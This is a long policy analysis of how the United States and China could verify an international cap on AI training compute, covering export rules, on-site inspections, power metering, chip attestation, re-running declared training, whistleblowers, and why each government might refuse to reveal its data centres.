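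The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule also covers several other countries under US arms embargoes. It applies worldwide and continues to apply if an owner later changes how the chips are used.

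"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8) or 16-bit precision (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750.

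This threshold is much lower than the size at which satellites become unreliable. If the rule works, the US government could learn about a Chinese customer renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, while an undeclared site of the same size in China would probably go undetected. The threshold would still be too high for the strictest proposed limits, since 750 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

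Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Their applications could give American officials a much better list of sites and customers than ChinaTalk could compile. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

The list would have gaps because the rule depends partly on what exporters know about their customers and does not cover Chinese-made chips in foreign data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together, but it does not add up everything one company rents around the world. Officials would need to combine records from several owners and countries to check a limit on total training.

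BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on American technology. Its purpose is not to provide evidence for a future agreement. Officials may refuse licences, and some operators are already trying to leave the business. Nanos and colleagues report that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused related loans.

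The rule could therefore make rented compute easier to observe but also reduce the amount rented. If Chinese companies replace those rentals with domestic chips in Inner Mongolia, Washington will have to estimate their compute from satellite images and chip sales, when it could have used a data centre's customer records.

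## What outsiders could confirm with China's cooperation

Even a full list of chips and the customers who rent them would not show what the chips had computed. Outsiders misjudge this in the United States too, where analysts can study permits, company filings and press reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high.

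The amount of hardware a company uses is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for an H100, that would rent about five billion chip-hours, enough at 40% utilisation for roughly 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. Nobody could tell from the total whether Anthropic had done dozens of large runs or spent nearly all the money on experiments and serving customers.

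Kaplan's figures also suggest that a useful cap would have to be fairly low, since one set at 10^26 operations would not have covered most of the year's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, could perform 10^25 operations in a month.

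Foreign inspectors can learn what chips ran only if the host state gives them access. Baker and colleagues list four claims that inspectors would have to establish: the declared work happened, it obeyed the rules, the declared sites did no other large jobs, and there are no undeclared sites. A cheat can exploit whichever claim inspectors are worst at checking, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

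Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It is unclear whether such an effort has begun. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure monitoring devices attached to chips, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. The combined total would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each, though funding may have grown since.

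### Declarations, inspections and seals

Cooperation would start with a declaration in which each operator lists its sites, its chips by model and serial number, how the chips are connected, and the large jobs it has run. A declaration proves nothing by itself, because a dishonest government would leave things out, but it gives inspectors something to check and commits China to an account that later evidence can contradict. China could begin soon, because cities such as Xiamen already collect many of the hardware details, though not manufacturers' serial numbers or a log of each job.

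Inspectors could then visit the declared sites. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing security cameras to make sure none are removed. Tamper-evident seals would show at the next visit whether anyone had opened a server. Nuclear inspectors check a building's design during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

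These methods can show how many chips a building holds and whether they stayed there, but not what they computed. They are fairly reliable even if the host is dishonest, because the inspectors do the counting. A host could still fill some racks with broken chips and move the working ones elsewhere, so inspectors would need to switch on a random sample.

Central control is an advantage for verification because Beijing could order Alibaba, China Telecom and a city-owned computing centre in Gansu to admit inspectors on the same terms, and punish any that refused. Washington would probably need new legislation to do the same.

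### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip count gives only an upper limit on the work done. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak. They propose *compute accounting*, in which inspectors add up the declared work and check that little chip time is left over. The simplest version is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

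Electricity meters on the servers would show how many chip-hours the site was active. Inspectors would subtract the chip-hours the operator had explained to find how many were unaccounted for. They would assume high utilisation when calculating the explained chip-hours, so that a cheat could not hide extra work by running unusually efficiently. But an honest, inefficient operator would then also have unexplained hours.

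Inspectors could instead try to estimate the number of operations from energy use. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its temperature. Training also repeats some calculations to save memory, so the hardware performs more operations than the model strictly requires. Inspectors could also compare a site's changing power use with the pattern the declared job should produce, although a clever operator might disguise a different job to match.

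A few standard meters could measure a whole data centre's power use, but precise readings for each chip might require changes to the servers. The methods for analysing the readings are less developed than the meters. If the host were dishonest, inspectors would have to seal the meters themselves and search for hidden power cables and generators before they could trust the readings.

Inspectors would also need to know each chip's true peak speed, and they could not rely on the manufacturer's data sheet for it. If Huawei understated a chip's speed by 20%, its owner would have a quarter more compute than the inspectors thought. The inspectors could instead test the chip against known ones or examine its circuits.

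Network taps could give more direct evidence by recording samples of the data that chips exchange. Keeping all the data would be impractical because, at the speeds Baker and colleagues consider, each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 0.1 to 10 seconds. The fastest links are proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so the best taps would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell from these samples whether a cluster ran only the declared program.

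Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that may be closer to ready. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within small groups, of 128 chips for example, but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model efficiently across many groups. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, it would also prevent large training runs that the agreement allowed, and it could gradually become less effective as methods for training over slow connections improve.

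### Attestation from Huawei and Nvidia chips

Attestation is a record about a chip's location, software or work that the chip signs with a secret key. A chip could show roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the delays would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. It could also sign a certificate that particular code and data had produced a particular model. In principle, attestation is the most precise check, because all the others infer a chip's activity from outside.

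Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have each built or announced a form of Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run approved code on data while keeping the data secret. The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic using this kind of technology.

The security record is discouraging, however. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable features. A company using such features to protect customer data might accept that risk, but an inspector would face a foreign government with much more time and money than a graduate student.

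For the US government, a Huawei chip would be the hardest case. A Chinese company designs it, a Chinese factory may make it and a Chinese operator would run it. The Chinese government could instruct all of them to cooperate in a deception. Somebody could copy the secret keys at the factory and use them to sign false records whose signatures would pass every check.

With an Nvidia chip in China, American officials would have more reason to trust the designer, but Chinese engineers would have physical control of the chip. If they extracted its key, they could make the chip appear to be in a declared data centre when it was somewhere else. Beijing would worry that the American chip could be used to spy on Chinese laboratories.

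American inspectors would have little reason to trust a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia, and Chinese inspectors would have little more reason to trust an Nvidia chip in Texas. If both countries relied on attestation from the chips they already use, each would have to trust a company that the other could pressure.

Nvidia's security features would also not cover Chinese-made chips, which ChinaTalk estimates supply about half the compute inside China. Smuggled Nvidia chips might have attestation features, but their owners could have reasons not to declare the chips.

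It may be possible to make a Huawei chip trustworthy enough. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could obtain the design, choose finished chips at random, strip them down and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would then check that the circuits matched the design and that the design itself had no hidden functions. They would also have to revoke the keys Huawei normally uses to approve software updates. This would be slow and expensive, and Huawei would have to reveal a great deal about its products. Replacing insecure chips could cost even more, since four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

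### What jointly built instruments would solve

Separate instruments avoid much of this difficulty. The two governments could agree on a simple, public design for a power sensor or network tap, watch the factory produce it, and each take apart a random sample of finished devices. Inspectors would seal the rest, keep them off the internet, and read them on site while the host watched. The Americans would then need to trust a small device they had helped build, and could rely much less on Huawei's honesty.

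This seems to be the most promising answer to mutual distrust. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable sensors and taps as open problems. Covering every data-centre chip could require millions of devices, although one per server or rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors.

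Even a trustworthy reading from a joint instrument can be too imprecise to determine what the chips ran, and the instrument measures only the chips it is attached to.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

To check a declared training run, inspectors would need its code, its data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. They would pick a random pair of consecutive checkpoints, rerun the declared training from the earlier one and see whether it produced the later one. For a model that serves users, they could repeat a sample of questions and compare the new answers with the originals.

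A match is good evidence, but it can be faked. A developer might write code that appears to train a model but copies in weights prepared earlier, or join records from different runs. Baker and colleagues recommend checking that the initial weights and the order of the data were random, which would make a false history much harder to construct. Researchers have tested these checks only in limited experiments. Random ordering also works poorly for reinforcement learning in which a model generates new training data as it learns.

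Inspectors would have to re-run the computations on computers that both sides trusted. In one arrangement, the inspecting country would supply and operate the chips in an inner room while the host guarded an outer room and controlled what information left. That information could be as little as a pass or a fail. Harack and colleagues rely on a similar "mutually verified data center" in one of their schemes, and building one is part of the remaining work.

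Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, so a run from Huawei chips might not match exactly when repeated on American ones. Inspectors could repeat it on Huawei chips, but then they would be relying on hardware they did not trust. Alternatively, Chinese developers could convert their code for other chips, and inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept as innocent.

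Once the trusted cluster and the defences against faked records existed, this check would work well even against a dishonest government, because the inspectors would do the calculations themselves. But they could only re-run declared work.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff who build and run large models may know about violations that instruments miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could interview staff or give them a safe way to report violations. Neither method needs new technology, so governments could start quickly.

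Baker and colleagues describe how whistleblowing might work where the authorities watch staff closely. Every relevant employee would regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors. All visits would last the same time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of their visit. Employees could check the company's declaration against what they knew of their own work. A representative from each side would supervise, but neither would see the employee's screen.

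Scher suggests offering whistleblowers large rewards, and asylum for them and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes that national leaders publicly declare secret AI projects a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. Xi could easily make that declaration, but an engineer with relatives in China might not trust it enough to come forward.

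Interviews should work fairly well when a company is hiding something from Beijing, because the central government would want people to talk. If Beijing ordered the breach, it could choose who attended, prepare their answers and keep the real participants away. Inspectors could compare the list of employees with research papers and social media, and a person told to impersonate an engineer might reveal the deception. But a small project with loyal staff could probably still go undetected.

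The number of potential witnesses may also fall. Scher expects AI systems to do much more AI research within several years, after which a secret project might need many chips but few human experts. Data centres would still need builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, who might notice the site without knowing what it was for.

### When Beijing controls the witnesses

Several of these checks may not be independent of one another. Inspectors could compare a chipmaker's sales records with an operator's job log, a grid company's electricity bills and staff members' recollections, but the Chinese government could influence all four.

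As an invented example, suppose each of the four sources would miss a breach half the time. If a company acted alone and the sources failed independently, all four would miss its breach about 6% of the time, so *a* in the earlier model would be about 94%. If Beijing ordered the breach and coordinated the accounts, all four might fail together half the time, so *b* would be only 50% and the four would reveal little more than one source would. A long list of Chinese records could therefore give foreigners too much confidence.

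Another Chinese record would barely reduce the chance of missing the state-sanctioned breach, but an instrument with the same failure rate that Beijing could not alter would cut it from 50% to 25%. A negotiator should therefore care more about who controls the evidence than about how many kinds China offers.

Beijing's control would be imperfect, since some people would make mistakes or keep old records. But a government that could order every operator to admit inspectors could also order every operator to tell them the same false story.

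### A declared site with 20,000 chips

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. China declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, in 2,500 servers. The operator reports that over 90 days it served users and trained some small models, using 5 × 10^25 operations in total. Beijing has ordered the operator to cooperate.

| Claim | Main check | Could inspectors settle it? |
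|---|---|---|
| The site has 20,000 working chips | Count them and switch on a random sample | Yes, with existing methods |
| The chips stayed there for 90 days | Cameras and seals | Mostly |
| The declared jobs took place | Re-run a sample | Probably, once a trusted cluster exists |
| The site did no other run above 10^24 operations | Power measurements and compute accounting | No, unless the measurements were very precise |
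| No group of 128 chips could have reached 10^24 operations in this period | Limits on network speed | Yes, if the limits worked throughout |
| China has no undeclared sites | Nothing at this site | No |

Inspectors could check the count fairly easily by testing a random sample of servers. If 3% of the servers contained broken chips, testing 100 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one such server.

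To check the declared jobs, inspectors could divide them into 30,000 equal segments and re-run 300, or 1%. The re-runs would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips about two weeks. To disguise 10^24 operations as declared work, the operator would have to falsify 2% of the segments. The sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one false segment, though inspectors would still have to recognise it as false.

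The operator would do better to leave the secret work out of its declaration. The site's chips were active for 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the declared jobs account for about 34.7 million of them. At that utilisation, the remaining 8.5 million would be enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 12 times the ceiling. But a site that ran only its declared jobs, at an average of 32% utilisation, would produce the same figures. To rule out a forbidden run in this way, inspectors would have to account for all but about 1.6% of the site's potential work.

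A higher cap would make the accounting much easier. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could not reach 10^26 operations in 90 days even if it did nothing else. Using this many unexplained hours every quarter, it would need about two years.

Limits on network speed could make the lower cap workable. A group of 128 chips could perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, so it could not exceed the cap in that time without help from other groups. It could exceed the cap alone in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would have to make sure that no run lasted that long. If these limits were in place from the start, China could offer quite convincing evidence about the declared site without revealing its models.

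None of this would help inspectors find a second building with 2,000 chips. That site could reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks, and at Horinger's efficiency it would need only about 4 megawatts, which satellites could easily miss. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for an agreement and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find them.

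Inspectors could also check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction, as Baker and colleagues propose. This could make it harder to divert large numbers of new chips. The chips already in China are a bigger problem. If the country has about 1.8 million H100e, 2,000 is roughly 0.1% of the total, far smaller than the uncertainty in any outside estimate. Inspectors would need a nearly complete inventory to notice so few missing chips.

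A cap on cluster size would let inspectors skip the power accounting and the re-running, but not the search for undeclared clusters.

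## What each government would have to reveal, and why it may refuse

China could probably give foreigners convincing evidence about a declared data centre, but doing so would also reveal where its chips came from, who uses them and how well they work. The United States would have to show Chinese inspectors much the same things. Either government might refuse even if it intended to comply with the limit.

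### Why proof can be dangerous to give

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could always let its rival inspect. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

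In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which a cheating government loses if the other side catches it or learns that its effort has succeeded. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

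With the invented values λ = 0.2, R = 10, k = 1 and G = 40, monitoring has to catch at least 62.5% of unfinished efforts. If G rises to 50 and nothing else changes, that minimum becomes 87.5%.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would gain more from using the knowledge than from keeping the deal. If that limit were 75% detection, a deal would be possible in the first case but not the second. AI that could decide a military rivalry would raise G, and therefore the amount of monitoring needed, without making that monitoring any safer to accept.

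The trade-off is worse for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare two kinds of country. In one, the press is free and civilians own the sites, so inspectors would learn little that was not already public. In the other, the government conceals much of its affairs and the military owns the sites. China is somewhere between the two, since private companies own many of its important data centres but the state controls the press and the main telecom operators. Beijing would therefore probably give up more secrets than Washington under the same inspection.

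A refusal is hard to interpret. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing some inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. He feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him, and American agents had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China turned inspectors away from a data centre, foreign governments could easily make the same mistake.

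### Where AI data centres fall

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley of Canada's Western University applies this problem to AI, using two variables that Vaynman developed with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is highly integrated.

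The table applies these variables to some older technologies and two kinds of compute limit. For the compute limits, the relevant distinction is between permitted and forbidden uses.

| Technology or rule | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely used is the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Narrowly |
| Plants that make nuclear fuel | Not without inspection | Narrowly |
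| Warships | Yes | Ships have many uses |
| Biotechnology | Often not, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Widely |
| Cap on cluster size | Usually, if the cap is high | Widely |
| Cap on training operations | Not from outside | Widely |

A high cap on cluster size is somewhat like a limit on warships, because a very large data centre is hard to disguise. A cap on training operations is closer to a limit on biotechnology, because the same chips can have both permitted and forbidden uses. They can serve a bank, a university, an intelligence agency and a forbidden training run, and inspectors looking for the training run might learn about the other work.

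Daley places large AI clusters between missiles and biotechnology as a verification problem. Their heavy use of power and cooling makes them conspicuous, but an inspector who studied their chips, network and workload could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Verifying a cap on cluster size would reveal less of this than verifying a cap on training, which is a good reason to start with cluster size.

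### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States asked for seven. The talks on a complete ban failed over this and other disagreements. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

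Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a bomb. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and 14% with seven. They would surely choose better than at random, but neither government could calculate how much doubt to accept.

His main argument is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose China sent the United States a daily count of the chips running at each declared site. In 2027, American analysts might learn only that each site was within its limit. By 2030, they might use a better AI system to combine the same stored reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and work out when each laboratory trained its models or how often its chips failed. China would have to consider what future AI systems could reveal before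 sending the first report.

Beijing might therefore send less information. Washington would then have more doubts about compliance, and American opponents of the agreement could use those doubts to demand more access. Those demands would make Beijing more worried about spying, and it might send even less.

Opponents of a compute limit could easily find ways it might be evaded. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, critics pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. They were right, but how useful this was for cheating depended on the geology and on whether a country could contain the explosion and hide the digging. Critics of a compute limit could similarly describe a training run spread over hundreds of small sites without explaining how anyone would build and operate them all in secret. Some of these objections would expose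 real flaws, while others would be meant only to block the agreement.

The loop that Daley describes is plausible but not inevitable. Better satellites need no cooperation from the host, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the 1970s missile limits possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. Daley's argument applies mainly to evidence that the host has to hand over. A new tool for analysing that evidence makes a deal easier or harder depending on whether it improves detection more than spying.

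Daley also assumes that both governments want some warning of each other's largest training runs. If one government expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to give the other that warning, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

### What a Chinese chip register would tell Washington

Smuggled chips would probably be the most awkward entries in an honest register. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half. An inspector who read the serial number on an Nvidia chip in Gansu could ask Nvidia who first bought it. American prosecutors could then trace the chain of dealers, and Chinese companies could lose a source of supply.

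Beijing would therefore have a reason to falsify the register even if it planned to comply with the limit. Foreign inspectors who found unregistered chips could not easily tell whether Beijing was protecting a smuggler or hiding a training cluster. Washington could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but Chinese officials might doubt that a later administration would honour it. The two sides could instead give every chip a new number that could not be traced to its sale. This would protect the dealers but make it harder for inspectors to check the register against Nvidia's records.

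Military use is another reason for secrecy. If the armed forces rent computing power from commercial operators, a full customer list would reveal which companies they use and roughly how much they need. Leaving the armed forces off the list would help only a little, because a block of chips with no named customer would attract attention. A register with exact locations could also serve as a target list in a war.

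Finally, a register would reveal how short of computing power China is. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have exposed how poorly armed it was, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

China's compute shortage is already known in broad terms. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to compute. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with US production of about 6.9 million.

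The details would still be valuable. The higher estimate for Huawei is more than two and a half times the lower one, and a register could show which was closer and how many Chinese chips had failed or were idle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, identifies foreign memory as one of the main constraints on Huawei. If the register showed which clusters were waiting for memory, American officials would know better where to tighten export controls. If it showed that China had more compute than they thought, they might tighten the controls anyway.

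### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials' public statements in 2026 emphasised sovereignty and the United Nations. In July China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security, and *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presented the paper as a call for equal AI sovereignty. In August the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian asked all parties to respect countries' digital sovereignty, according to *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). He was responding to a report that Washington would stop its AI partners from joining overlapping initiatives, and was not talking about inspectors.

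In September a reporter asked another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said the UN should be the main channel for governing it. He did not endorse a slowdown or mention inspection.

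These statements give Beijing a ready argument for refusing inspectors, but they are not a refusal. A sovereign government can agree to inspections, and Beijing might find them easier to accept from a UN body than from Washington.

Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, addresses verification much more directly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that the two countries should not wait for trust, since Cold War arms control worked through seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Dong wants continuous, jointly designed checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also complains that American safety standards can shield American companies and shut out competitors, and so would be unlikely to accept a system that Washington designed alone. Dong focuses mainly on testing models and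 recording what they do, but much of the argument would also apply to compute.

Dong's colleague Sun Chenghao is more cautious about military matters. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) considers nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and recommends cooperating on less sensitive subjects. China's willingness to disclose information about its large AI clusters could depend heavily on whether its leaders see them as strategic capabilities or as commercial infrastructure.

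The two countries' positions are almost reversed on access to models. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers have argued they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and that people in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. An American request to inspect Chinese chips could arouse the same suspicion in Beijing.

American export controls make the request harder. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese participants argued that the restrictions leave laboratories with less compute for safety testing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report also predicts little Chinese interest in proposals based on the risk of AI escaping human control, one of the main arguments for a compute limit. Proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI may attract more interest, but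 they would not obviously require a cap on national laboratories' compute.

### What Beijing would have to check

Under a compute limit, Beijing would have much more to check than Washington would, though most discussion is about how Washington would check Beijing. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million H100e. By those shares, the United States would have had about 16 million and China a little over 2 million.

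If each country declared its chips to within 1%, the error could hide about 160,000 H100e in the United States but only about 22,000 in China. Beijing would need the American inventory to be about seven times as accurate as the Chinese one to be as sure as Washington that no cluster of a given size was missing.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger data centre at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, roughly half of what China officially reported for the whole country in June 2026. A cap of 100,000 H100e per site would allow Horinger at its present size but force SpaceX to break up Colossus 2. The US government might well reject the cap for that reason alone.

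Beijing would at least have fewer owners to deal with, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including their data centres abroad. The companies' stock-market filings, building permits and local press coverage would also help Chinese analysts find large sites and estimate how fast those sites were growing.

These sources reveal much less about what happens inside, so Chinese officials checking a cap on training would still need cooperation from American companies.

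The US government has also become more secretive about frontier AI. Asia Society reports that the June 2026 executive order on AI set up a classified benchmark for deciding which models need special attention, because a public one could reveal American cyber capabilities. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause publication of its model evaluations. If the US keeps its benchmark secret, it could find it hard to let Chinese inspectors examine the models.

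### What Washington could enforce

The Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Tech Policy Press describes American practice as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide who may have access to a model. It says China is moving towards similar control by requiring its most capable models to be closed.

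Officials acted against Anthropic because foreigners might misuse its model. A company that trained a model above an agreed ceiling but let only its American staff use it would present a different legal problem. The US government could perhaps interpret export-control law broadly enough to cover that case, but a new law would provide a more secure legal basis.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could eventually provide useful evidence about compute, since they might see internal records that journalists can't. But they will work for the companies, and the first standards, due in January 2027, concern internal controls. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three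 of the five largest owners of AI compute, are not among the six.

Washington also has reasons to keep inspectors out. Asia Society mentions American concern about Chinese cyber operations against critical infrastructure and about the copying of American models through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Intelligence agencies would worry about inspectors visiting data centres that handle their work. Some American hawks already think Beijing would sign an AI agreement only to cheat, and they would use any loss of secrets as an argument against the agreement.

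### Openness and central control

Openness probably does more than central control to make a limit verifiable. Beijing's power over data centre owners helps foreigners only when Beijing chooses to use it for them. Chinese analysts, however, can use the building permit for an American data centre even if Washington doesn't want them to have it.

Openness should also make a state-sanctioned breach harder to hide. A secret American cluster would need suppliers, builders and staff, and some of them could talk to a journalist or a member of Congress. But exposure is far from certain, because the United States runs classified programmes too and could put a cluster inside one.

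Coe and Vaynman describe a similar imbalance in the Cold War. American officials thought the Soviet Union could learn a great deal from their open society, so they wanted inspections to make up the difference, and Moscow resisted. Beijing might see little reason to admit American inspectors in return for information it could mostly get anyway. It would have a better reason to admit them under a cap on training, because it can't learn what a cluster has computed from newspapers or permits.

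For that kind of cap, Beijing would want a US government that could make companies open their records, while Washington would want evidence from China that the Chinese government could not alter. Neither country offers both, and a more powerful American regulator could make the cap easier to enforce without making China easier to check.

### Ways to reveal less

A government that refuses now may agree later. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can lead rivals to sign agreements they had avoided. Rivals that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Negotiators could make better use of such an opportunity if they already had ways to protect each side's secrets.

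The simplest protection is reciprocity. Each country would open its sites on the same terms, so a government that demanded intrusive checks would have to accept them at home. But if the United States had seven times as many sites as China, an equal number of visits to each country would cover only a seventh as large a share of American sites as of Chinese ones. Making visits proportional to the number of sites would mean seven Chinese inspections in America for every American inspection in China, which Congress might reject.

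The two governments could also start by monitoring only commercial sites. The nuclear deal with Iran allowed extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Exempting military sites would protect Chinese and American military secrets, but it would leave each government an obvious place to put a forbidden cluster.

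Another approach is to tell inspectors only whether a site has passed. During the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Instruments in a data centre could similarly report whether a cluster stayed under its limit, but not the exact figure.

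Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors choose the questions. Suppose a site has between zero and 100,000 working chips, and inspectors want to know how many. They could ask whether it has more than 50,000, then, depending on the answer, more than 25,000 or 75,000, and keep halving the range. Ten answers would narrow the range to about 100 chips. The governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could repeat them.

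Daley's broader requirement is *filterability*, which means that the inspected country can check what the instruments collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that this could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Even with a filter, inspectors would need more detail after a failed check to find out whether the cause was a breach or a broken sensor, and Beijing might refuse to provide it.

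A neutral organisation could hold the detailed evidence and give each government only its conclusion. Both governments would have to believe that the organisation was honest and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. They would also find it difficult to agree on an organisation, because Beijing prefers the UN and the White House is wary of global governance.

Joint technical tests could begin before the governments agreed on any of this. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for another 20-year programme, so he recommends short cycles that unofficial groups could start. Dong also wants Chinese, American and other scientists to develop verification together. The industry has shown some support. In July 2026, leading figures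 from the major AI developers asked the US government to back tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

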